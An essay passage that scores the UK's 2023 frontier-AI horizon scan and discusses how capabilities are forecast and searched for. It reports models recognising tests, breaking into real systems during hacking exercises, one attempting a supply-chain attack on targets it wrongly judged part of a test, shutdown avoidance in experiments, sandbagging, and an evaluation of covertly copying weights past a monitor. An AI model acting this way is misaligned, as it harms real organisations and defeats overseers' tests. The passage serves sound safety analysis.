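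Wei and colleagues had already conceded some of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models were giving more probability to the correct answer while their scores stayed near chance. But other researchers have found jumps that persist under less strict scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two broad exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and found that performance began to improve rapidly only once a model's loss fell below a certain level, even on measures that give partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, although these include word length and vocabulary, which are far from being useful skills. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the question as still open.

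All-or-nothing scoring probably explains most of the reported jumps, but it is often the right way to score. An AI system that gets only nine of the ten steps in a computer break-in right still fails to break in. A useful or dangerous ability can therefore arrive quickly, even if the underlying skill has been improving steadily for years. Measures that give partial credit are valuable as a warning, because someone who tracked the number of wrong steps would have seen the jump coming.

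### Predicting scores on known tasks

Predicting task scores has turned out to be difficult, although more careful measurement should make it possible if the jumps come from marking. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to multiple-choice tests. A model may raise the probability it gives to the right answer from 20% to 30%, but if it also raises one wrong answer from 15% to 35%, it now gets the question wrong. On one science test, the probability of the right answer closely followed computing power for about 90% of the questions, but for only 40% after the researchers compared it with the probabilities of the wrong answers on offer. Partial credit did little to restore the relationship. Forecasters therefore have to predict how much probability a model will give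 to the wrong answers as well as the right one.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend, or fell as the models improved. Results on the same task could also differ between research teams. On a test of common sense, one team's scores rose and fell while another's followed a smooth curve, and the two teams had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Most of the models were small, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may make prediction more reliable.

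Newer methods seem better. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds prompt length to the equation and predicts the scores of two versions of Llama 2, an openly available model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed equation with a neural network trained on the records of many earlier models. Its average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, and it also worked on tasks not in its training data.

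The network in that last result can't foresee an ability that nobody has tested, because it needs a record of a model's accuracy on a task before it can predict the rest. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, put the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" in its news story about the 2023 paper. That may be right for any ability that somebody is measuring. An analyst in 2019 could have counted correct digits in the sums of small models and had good reason to expect that larger ones would learn to add. But the analyst would first have had to think of giving sums to a program that predicts text. Progress may be just as smooth on a task that nobody has thought of, but nobody will see it because nobody is measuring it.

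A collection of tests, like a horizon scanner's list, contains only what somebody thought to include. Outside researchers contributed the tasks in BIG-Bench, for example. Wei and colleagues suggest that the tasks models still fail are the best candidates for future abilities. Watching those tasks is a sensible way to look for unexpected success on known tasks, but it doesn't help with tasks missing from the collection.

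### Too slow on things already named

Forecasters have also been badly wrong about AI when asked about specific developments in advance. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic.

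Todd, a writer on AI, was more bullish than most, but his forecast was still too low. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

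Todd thinks he misread low scores. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he tended to treat the first as a gain of two points. The ten-step table shows how easy this mistake is to make, since a forecaster who sees a score rise from 0.1% to 1.3% is unlikely to guess that two more gains in skill of the same size will bring it to 60%. Todd also gave too little weight to a speed-up that had begun in 2024.

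Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected about four of their milestones to arrive by January 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted two that had. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario of very rapid progress that they had helped to write. They found that progress on the measurable parts had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised that figure to 75%. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

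These were all errors of the first grade, because the forecasters had a named test, a threshold and a date, and got the date wrong. Better calibration would fix much of this error, but it would not add missing milestones to the list. A reader of the 2016 survey who halved every forecast time would have expected AI to write school essays by early 2021, which would have been a good guess. The list would still have had 32 separate milestones and no entry for a single model that could do many of them.

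## Scoring the British government's 2023 scan of frontier AI

In October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, the British government published three papers on what AI might soon be able to do and what could go wrong. It wrote them for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting that opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The papers were a horizon scan because officials had to decide which abilities and dangers to include, whereas the researchers who answered the 2016 survey had put dates on milestones chosen by others. By December 2026, enough had happened to score the scan.

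### What the papers listed

The fullest list of future capabilities is in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The Government Office for Science spent April to September 2023 reading the literature and consulting more than 50 experts. They included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, academics from several disciplines, and officials from the police and intelligence agencies. The office reports no scoring rounds for the list, so an odd idea apparently did not need a good median score to get in. It lists capabilities in four places:

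- Some experts expected models to handle more types of data, adapt to individual users, write longer structured text, solve more complex mathematics, analyse and chart data, and work in languages with little written material.
- To become more general, models would need better memory, planning, accuracy, autonomy and understanding of the physical world, and some ability to improve themselves after release.
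- Models might also learn to recognise their situation, such as whether they are in a test or in real use, and to cooperate and negotiate with people and other AIs.
- Five capabilities could make AI a threat to human survival. Four of them repeat earlier items, and the fifth is evading shutdown or human oversight, for example by copying itself to other computers.

Annex A then sorts the likely risks into eight categories:

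1. New capabilities for a malicious person or group.
2. Misapplication by somebody who means no harm.
3. Poor performance at the intended task, such as biased decisions.
4. Unintended outcomes when AI systems interact with each other.
5. Effects on society, politics and the economy.
6. Loss of human control, after which an autonomous model does harm.
7. Overreliance on AI that people cannot later undo.
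8. Public worry that stops people from getting the benefits.

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is shorter and covers a period that has already ended. It draws on intelligence assessments as well as published research and leaves out military uses. The government expected AI to be "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones". It also wrote that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge, meaning a probability of at least 95% on the scale it used.

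The main paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, discusses harms to society, misuse and loss of control. It is often more specific than Annex A because it describes experiments researchers had already run. It also concedes that nobody could reliably predict which new capabilities a larger model would gain.

### Fixing the list of arrivals

Scoring the scan fairly requires a list of what has emerged since, taken from a source other than the 2023 papers. The best available source is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce. Its contents page has eight risk headings, and an opening summary describes what had changed since January 2025.

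The 2026 report is less independent of the 2023 scan than it looks. Governments commissioned the series at the Bletchley Park summit, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the series, reviewed the British discussion paper in 2023, and Hinton and at least five other contributors to Annex A also worked on the 2026 report. People who helped choose the headings in 2023 may have kept using them, which would make the 2023 scan look better than it was.

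Six arrivals come from the 2026 report's summary and headings: advanced mathematics, long tasks without human help, cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, models that recognise when they are being tested, and loss of control. Scams, deepfakes and unreliable answers are also on its list, but AI was already causing them in 2023, so it was too late to foresee them. Emotional reliance on chatbots fits the report's heading "Risks to human autonomy", although some people already relied on them this way in 2023. The weaknesses in cryptography came to light after the report appeared in February 2026.

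The last two are on the list because they looked like possible misses, which probably lowers the score, while the overlap in personnel probably raises it. In the table, lead time is measured from October 2023 to the first well-documented case. A 2023 wording counts as narrow if someone could have used it to write a test or change a rule.

| Arrival | Nearest wording in 2023 | Grain | Grade of novelty | Lead time |
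|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising tests | Telling testing from deployment | Narrow | First | 5 months |
| Finding software flaws | Vulnerability discovery | Narrow | First | 1 year |
| Long tasks without help | Agents that take long sequences of actions | Narrow | First | 17 months |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Weapon instruction | Narrow | First | About 18 months |
| Breaking into real systems unasked | Autonomous cyberattacks, loss of control | Narrow | First | Just over 2 years |
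| Research mathematics | "More complex mathematics" | Broad | Second | None at a useful grain |
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Intimacy as a route to manipulation, overreliance | Broad | Second | None |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Cyber-attacks, mathematics | Broad | Second | None |

The scan's recall is 5 out of 8, or 63%, if only narrow wordings count, and 100% if broad ones count too. For the six arrivals from the 2026 report alone, recall on narrow wordings is 5 out of 6. The eight are not a random sample, and even if they were, a score of 5 out of 8 would be compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 85%.

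### Models that recognise tests

The scan's best hit is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, testers learn little about how it will behave in use. Annex A names this ability and warns that it could lead testers to miss harmful characteristics, and either claim could have turned out to be wrong.

AI safety researchers had discussed the problem for years before the office raised it, and the office cites *Taken out of context*, a paper on measuring situational awareness in language models that had come out a few weeks earlier. Bringing the problem to ministers was still useful, but the lead time was short. In March 2024, an Anthropic employee described how Claude 3 Opus, when asked an odd question about pizza toppings with the answer hidden in a pile of documents, remarked that it might be in a test.

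In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic had an automated investigator look inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the investigator found these signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic's wording makes the figure hard to interpret, and that the company does not estimate how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in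 which direction.

The office was less accurate about timing. Evaluators doubt their results for this reason in only one of its five scenarios, which is set close to 2030, just after a company has launched something it calls artificial general intelligence. In reality, the problem was common about four years earlier. AI forecasters usually err in this way, predicting the right development but expecting it too late.

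### Agents, software flaws and weapons

In 2023 the best-known autonomous agent was AutoGPT, which broke a goal into steps and often got stuck in a loop. The discussion paper describes agents as systems that take long sequences of actions towards a goal. It cites tests in which agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles and failed to identify a company's newest employees. Such tests already existed, so an institute could have started measuring progress as soon as the paper was published.

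METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found in March 2025 that the best models succeeded at least half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026 that task length had reached 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks. But greater autonomy is a safe prediction, and none of the summit papers included an estimate of how long the tasks might become.

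The prediction that AI would find flaws in software was riskier. Annex B calls experiments in "vulnerability discovery" much less mature than other uses of AI in hacking, and the discussion paper warns of agents that exploit flaws by themselves. The category was already known, since the US defence research agency DARPA had held a contest for automatic flaw-finding programs in 2016 and announced another, this time with AI companies, in August 2023.

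Google announced in November 2024 that its Big Sleep agent had found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program inside most phones and browsers. Anthropic later showed that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws by itself across a wide range of software. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). A few days later OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The summit papers gave governments a year's notice before Google's announcement and nearly three years' notice before the August 2026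 warnings.

Annex B also warned that AI could assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but does not think it could replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. This hit is less certain than the others because it rests on companies' judgements of what models could do, which no attack has tested.

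The sixth risk category, loss of human control, is hard to score because it could mean anything from a small accident to human extinction. Several small accidents have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, one from January 2026, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

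The AI Security Institute also had an incident that month, when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

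The discussion paper had specifically warned of systems that carry out their own cyberattacks on the internet, which is close enough to these cases to count as a hit. The cases are much weaker evidence for the larger fear in Annex A, that a model could resist correction while it gains control of critical systems.

### Research mathematics

The office's prediction that AI would "solve more complex mathematics" was a poor guide to what happened. At the time, GPT-4 scored in the bottom fifth on an American competition for school pupils, so a model with an average score would have made the prediction true. AI reached gold-medal standard on the questions of the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem the following year.

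Proving new theorems is a different category from passing exams, because other people can build on a new theorem or, in cryptography, use it in an attack. The office cites a series of surveys of machine-learning researchers and could have borrowed sharper wording from the 2016 survey, which included a milestone for proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

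By 2025 some people had become strongly attached to chatbots. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model that August, many users protested, some describing the loss as a bereavement, and within days the company restored it for paying users. In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

The nearest heading in Annex A is "overreliance". The paper's passage on catastrophic risks describes this as people giving AI more control over critical systems until they depend on systems they don't fully understand. That description fits a power company that can no longer run its grid without AI, but not a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night. A lenient scorer could still count the teenager's case as overreliance.

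The discussion paper came much closer. It describes a companion chatbot, built on GPT-3, that quickly won users' "trust and intimacy", and quotes a user who was "happily retired from human relationships". A footnote cites the case of a man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. But the companion chatbot appears in the part on loss of control, as evidence that an AI system could exploit such intimacy to manipulate people. The paper never discusses whether the attachment might harm somebody even without manipulation.

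The officials therefore collected the weak signal but classified it under a different threat. They already had the right study, so a wider search would not have helped. A reader who asked what else the study might mean could have identified the capability category they missed.

Specialists had known about emotional reliance on chatbots for decades. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he later wrote with alarm about how readily people confided in it. Emotional reliance therefore belongs in the second grade, known to specialists but missing from the scanner's list. The office had a defensible reason for its focus, since it treated current risks as covered by other reports and concentrated on future ones. But a harm that already existed on a small scale, and then grew with the number of users, could easily be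 left out of both.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data private and to prove who sent it. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

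The announcement followed a confusing week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending* that on 2 December the US National Security Agency urged everyone to speed up the change, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The agency and two other government bodies then had to add that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

None of the three summit papers mentions cryptography. The discovery would fit under "cyber-attacks" and "more complex mathematics", but neither heading would have led an official to ask which codes a machine might break. Annex B comes closest, describing a realistic possibility that AI would speed up the development of quantum computers. These could break much of today's encryption, but the 2026 models did not need one.

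Specialists had long considered using machine learning to break codes. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest discussed the links between the two fields in a 1991 lecture. In 2019 Aron Gohr used a neural network to improve attacks on a weakened version of Speck, a cipher designed by the National Security Agency. In 2022 a team that included researchers at Meta trained transformers to attack small versions of a mathematical problem behind post-quantum encryption. This work concerned programs built for code-breaking, whereas the 2026 models were general-purpose. But someone who expects a general-purpose model to do research mathematics could easily also expect it to do the mathematics of codes.

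The contributors to Annex A included officials from GCHQ, the British intelligence agency responsible for codebreaking, who were better placed than almost anyone to think of this. Outsiders cannot tell whether they missed it or thought of it but could not say so in a public paper. Secrecy caused a similar problem in 1937, when the civilian panel never heard about the radar sets.

The December announcement followed an earlier warning. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other targets a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who called AI a "massive new public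 cryptanalysis capability" and thought it had come at an ideal time, while the world was still choosing its new standards. A reader of the July post had four months' notice of the December announcement. The companies are not publishing exactly when they made the later discoveries, so the true lead time may be shorter.

The damage may be small for a reason unrelated to the 2023 scan. Governments had spent about ten years preparing new encryption to resist quantum computers, and this preparation happens to work against these weaknesses too. Supporters of scanning can fairly say that planning for a named threat helped with an unnamed one. But the help depended on luck, because the new standards use different mathematics from the codes in which the models found the weaknesses.

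### False alarms

Annex A lists 15 distinct future capabilities. Thirteen have arrived at least in part, a precision of 87%. That figure overstates how well the scan did, because eight of the 15 predict only that models will do more of something or do it better, which would be wrong only if progress stopped. Another, analysing and charting data, is on the discussion paper's list of things that AI could already do.

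Four of the six remaining predictions, which were open to doubt, have come true: adapting to individual users, working in less common languages, recognising tests, and cooperating with people and other AIs. Counting only these six, the precision falls to 67%, which is still good for a list of this kind.

The two capabilities that have not arrived are self-improvement after release and evading shutdown. Models have tried to avoid shutdown in experiments designed to elicit this behaviour, but nobody has reported one copying itself beyond its owners' control in ordinary use. Self-improvement is harder to judge. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. In a separate assessment that month, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI's help with the research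 probably explained most of the speed-up. So AI is helping people build its successors, but it is not doing what Annex A describes, which is rewriting itself after release.

Some of the forecasts in Annex B also have dates. The government thought that by 2025 AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully and open models were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones. Both forecasts held, but the first held only narrowly, since Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign.

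The prediction that AI would mostly amplify existing risks was broadly right for crime, where fraudsters, hackers and propagandists got faster and cheaper tools. The prediction fits the capabilities that appeared in 2026 less well. Criminals have long broken into computers, but no earlier tool recognised that somebody was testing it or attacked a stranger without instructions. Annex B deals mainly with what people might do with AI, while these newer risks come from how the models behave.

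The scan's statement that unanticipated threats were "almost certain" to arrive was sensible, and the misses on cryptography and emotional reliance support it. A scorer should not count that statement as a hit on either of them, because otherwise no scan that included the same sentence could ever miss anything.

### Whether broad headings did the work

The eight risk categories would have fitted whatever happened, as a decoy event shows. AI trading agents have not crashed a stock market, but such a crash would have fitted the categories for poor performance, interactions between AI systems and effects on the economy. The lenient recall of 100% is therefore not evidence that the scan predicted well.

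This objection applies less to the five narrow hits. In 2023 experts disagreed about whether language models could reason and plan or only matched patterns in their training data, and Annex A describes the debate at length. If the sceptics had been right, the predictions about agents and autonomous hacking might well have failed. However, the three papers total tens of thousands of words, and searching that much text will turn up more matches than reading a list of 15 items. A stricter test would score only the ten items that an official had picked in 2023 as most deserving preparation.

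The five hits are also more impressive as summaries than as discoveries, because researchers had already published an experiment or a warning about each one. The papers cite many of these publications. The officials told ministers what other people already knew, roughly as Sutherland's panel does for conservationists.

### Whether three years is long enough

The office set its scenarios in 2030, so it could reasonably object to anyone scoring them in 2026. The objection holds for the false alarms, because self-improvement and evasion of shutdown may still arrive.

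The scan's misses will still be misses in 2030, because capabilities such as cryptography have already arrived without being on the list. If anything, recall will probably fall over time. The abilities that arrived soonest were mostly ones that researchers could already see in a weak form in 2023, which made them the easiest to list. Abilities that arrive in 2029 will have left fewer traces for the scan to find.

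### Whether anyone was taken wholly by surprise

Someone on record had thought of each of the eight arrivals by October 2023, so none belongs in the third or fourth grade of novelty. This is not very reassuring, because the search started from the events, as the Defense Science Board's did. The list of arrivals also came from experts who sort events under familiar headings and might not recognise a new category they had no name for. Presumably nobody outside a few intelligence agencies knew of the particular weaknesses in cryptography, but these are new findings within a known category.

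The best candidate for a real surprise is how Mythos 5 went wrong in July 2026. The danger of test recognition described in Annex A is that a model will behave well in a test and badly in real use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined how the model came to attempt a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). When they replayed the situation in a simulation, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test, although the targets in the original incident were real people.

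The mistaken belief may have been more an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in other companies' models.

Test recognition and autonomous hacking were both on the 2023 list, but none of the summit papers combines them in this way. If nobody else had done so either, this would be a surprise of the third grade, meaning a new combination of known parts. A thorough search of papers and online discussions from before October 2023 might still find a description of it.

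## How AI safety institutes can look for capabilities on no list

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has to decide what a model might be able to do before it can write a capability evaluation, a test for that ability. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) describes how the institute turns a general worry into a test score. This process can leave out an unfamiliar capability.

### From a worry to a score

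For hacking, the route has four steps:

1. Staff choose a risk domain. AISI works on six: cyber misuse, science that people could misuse, other criminal misuse, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI's influence on people.
2. They write threat models, which are worked-out accounts of how a capability could lead to harm. AISI and government security experts imagine attacks that could do serious damage, then define what a model would have to be able to do to help with each one.
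3. They build evaluations for those capabilities. By May 2025 AISI had more than 80 automated cyber tests, the hardest of which needed roughly the skills of an expert.
4. They run the tests on a model, before its release if they have access, and score it.

AISI favours domains where AI could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, where the most advanced models make the danger much worse, and where a government body is well placed to help. Its six domains are so broad that few serious dangers would fall outside all of them. Capabilities that get missed are usually left out later, when staff turn a domain into a list of things to test.

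Code-breaking, for example, clearly belongs under cyber misuse, but AISI's examples of cyber capabilities are vulnerability research, intelligence and reconnaissance, and the development of tools and malware. A model could be ordinary at all three and still find a weakness in a cipher. AISI keeps some of its methods secret, so it may have had a test for code-breaking. If it didn't, nothing later in the process would have exposed the gap, because a missing test produces no score.

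For autonomous systems, AISI looks for gaps more systematically. It borrows fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries, where engineers start with an accident and work back through everything that would have to go wrong first. To study whether a model could copy itself across the internet, AISI broke this down into smaller abilities and built 50 tasks to cover them. In one task, the model has to secretly copy out a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, while doing a legitimate job that another AI monitors. This is a good way to find missing steps that could lead to an accident, but someone has to think of the accident first.

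AISI says its domains may change and that it will continue to "scan the horizon", but the agenda does not explain how. The only emerging area it names is child sexual abuse material made with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had already published a report on that problem in October 2023, so for AISI it was at best a surprise of the second grade.

The agenda did better on emotional reliance on chatbots, which the 2023 government scan had listed under the wrong threat. AISI was studying one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems three months before users protested at the loss of GPT-4o. It still treated these bonds mainly as a way to manipulate people, but it also planned to check whether people who take personal advice from AI end up better or worse off.

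### How a new risk gets onto an official list

AI companies also test their own models, and the law now influences what they test for. The European Union's AI Act has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a company with a very advanced model must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, in three stages:

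1. The company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its sources can include literature reviews, forecasts, expert panels, past incidents and the way people use its models.
2. It keeps the risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.
3. It writes scenarios for those risks and evaluates the model against them.

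The first stage is effectively a horizon scan, and almost anything would fit under its headings. The second stage is much stricter. Emotional reliance could get onto the initial list, since the drafters give public mental health as an example of what to consider. But a company could then remove it on the grounds that it isn't specific to the most capable models, because people were confiding in ELIZA in 1966. It will also be hard to use an early signal of any kind to show a significant impact on a market of about 450 million people.

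The code also requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is its most promising provision for catching an unlisted capability. However, the testing is meant to improve the company's understanding of a risk it has already identified, so a tester exploring cyber offence who notices something odd about the model's legal reasoning has no clear duty to pursue it. An odd result could still enter the framework later, because the company must review the whole framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a near miss.

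The EU's AI Office was poorly placed to fill the gap. In a statement published with the code in 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting warned that scanning the frontier of AI was "nobody's job" at the office, where staff constantly had urgent deadlines to meet. They recommended a foresight unit made up of people with a strong technical record.

OpenAI sets a high bar for adding a capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria:

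- Somebody can trace a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Nobody could cause the same harm with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Three areas qualified in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The criteria keep a safety team focused on the worst dangers, but a capability that nobody has thought through can't meet the first two. A capability needs a threat model to get onto the list, and the company mostly writes threat models for capabilities already on it.

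OpenAI eases the problem with a second list, Research Categories, for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for the first. This is a good idea, similar to publishing the items that only one expert on a panel named. The 2025 list had five entries, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than in real use. AI safety researchers had been discussing all five for years, so the list gives OpenAI a place to record dangers that are only partly understood but is not evidence that OpenAI can find new ones.

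OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk, or "unknown unknowns", in the first version of its framework, a beta from December 2023. The 2025 account of how the company chooses categories describes a broad assessment that draws on internal research and outside advice. It does not mention the workstream, though the same work may have continued under another name.

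Laws can lead a company to add a category to its list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, includes harmful manipulation, which is not one of the company's three tracked areas. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit it better than testing before. For all the risks it covers, the company uses evaluations to test threats and scenarios it has already identified through threat modelling, so an unlisted capability is missed at the same stage as at AISI.

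Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, and adds that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Borrowing spreads good practice, but it also means a dozen companies can agree on a list without having checked it independently. Two health agencies that read the same journals have the same problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. That would help most if some reviewers came from other fields and were allowed to ask what was missing.

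### Searching a model that already exists

Once a company has trained a model, people can look for abilities without deciding in advance which ones matter. Five methods are available:

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Expert probing | A model, specialists and time to experiment | A judgement of the most that a skilled user could get from it |
| Automated discovery | A model, and another that writes tasks for it | Thousands of tasks the model can or cannot do |
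| Transcript review | Full records of tests already run | Behaviour that the scores did not capture |
| Analysis of use | Data on what people do with released models | Uses that nobody planned for |
| Incident reports | Accounts of things that went wrong | Confirmed cases, often after some harm |

**Expert probing.** AISI puts specialists in hacking and in AI on the same team and lets them try whatever they like with a model. It found that its quick automated tests often understated what a sophisticated attacker could do, and that probing gave a better idea of the upper limit. AISI has not said how often these sessions turn up something outside the specialists' domain. The choice of experts matters a great deal, since hackers will mostly try hacking. An institute could cheaply add a few sessions with cryptographers, nurses, accountants or teachers.

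Institutes can also probe an AI system by giving it one long, realistic job. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an AI agent to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, when it lost track of where some login details were stored. The exercise cost about $1,000. Developing the app accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

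The researchers had chosen the task of publishing an app, so it was not an unlisted capability. But the agent's records also showed behaviour they had not asked about: the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form and changed how it worked to use less computing power. Kapoor and colleagues concede that two groups running similar exercises may get results that can't be compared. They also concede that a single run is little evidence of how reliably an agent would succeed, though in a search for new capabilities, one success is enough to show that a capability exists.

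Any of these tests can miss an ability if the agent has too little computing power. AISI reported in 2026 that raising an agent's computing limit changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

**Automated discovery.** Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", write tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both parts. The system repeats four steps:

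1. The scientist receives a sample of the tasks found so far. The archive starts with trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!"
2. It writes a new family of tasks as computer code, with instructions and a way to mark the answers, and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. It compares the new tasks with the most similar ones in the archive and drops them unless they are "interestingly new".
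4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, at about 10 cents a task. GPT-4o solved a new logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to do three arithmetic operations in a row. Online survey participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marking mostly agreed with the participants' marking, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. It was slightly too generous, and it agreed less on very difficult tasks.

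About 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from finished. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist produced similar collections of tasks. When Lu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, it produced 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, in 46 clusters. Some tasks were much stranger, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echoes. The choice of scientist therefore matters as much as the choice of people for a panel, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists.

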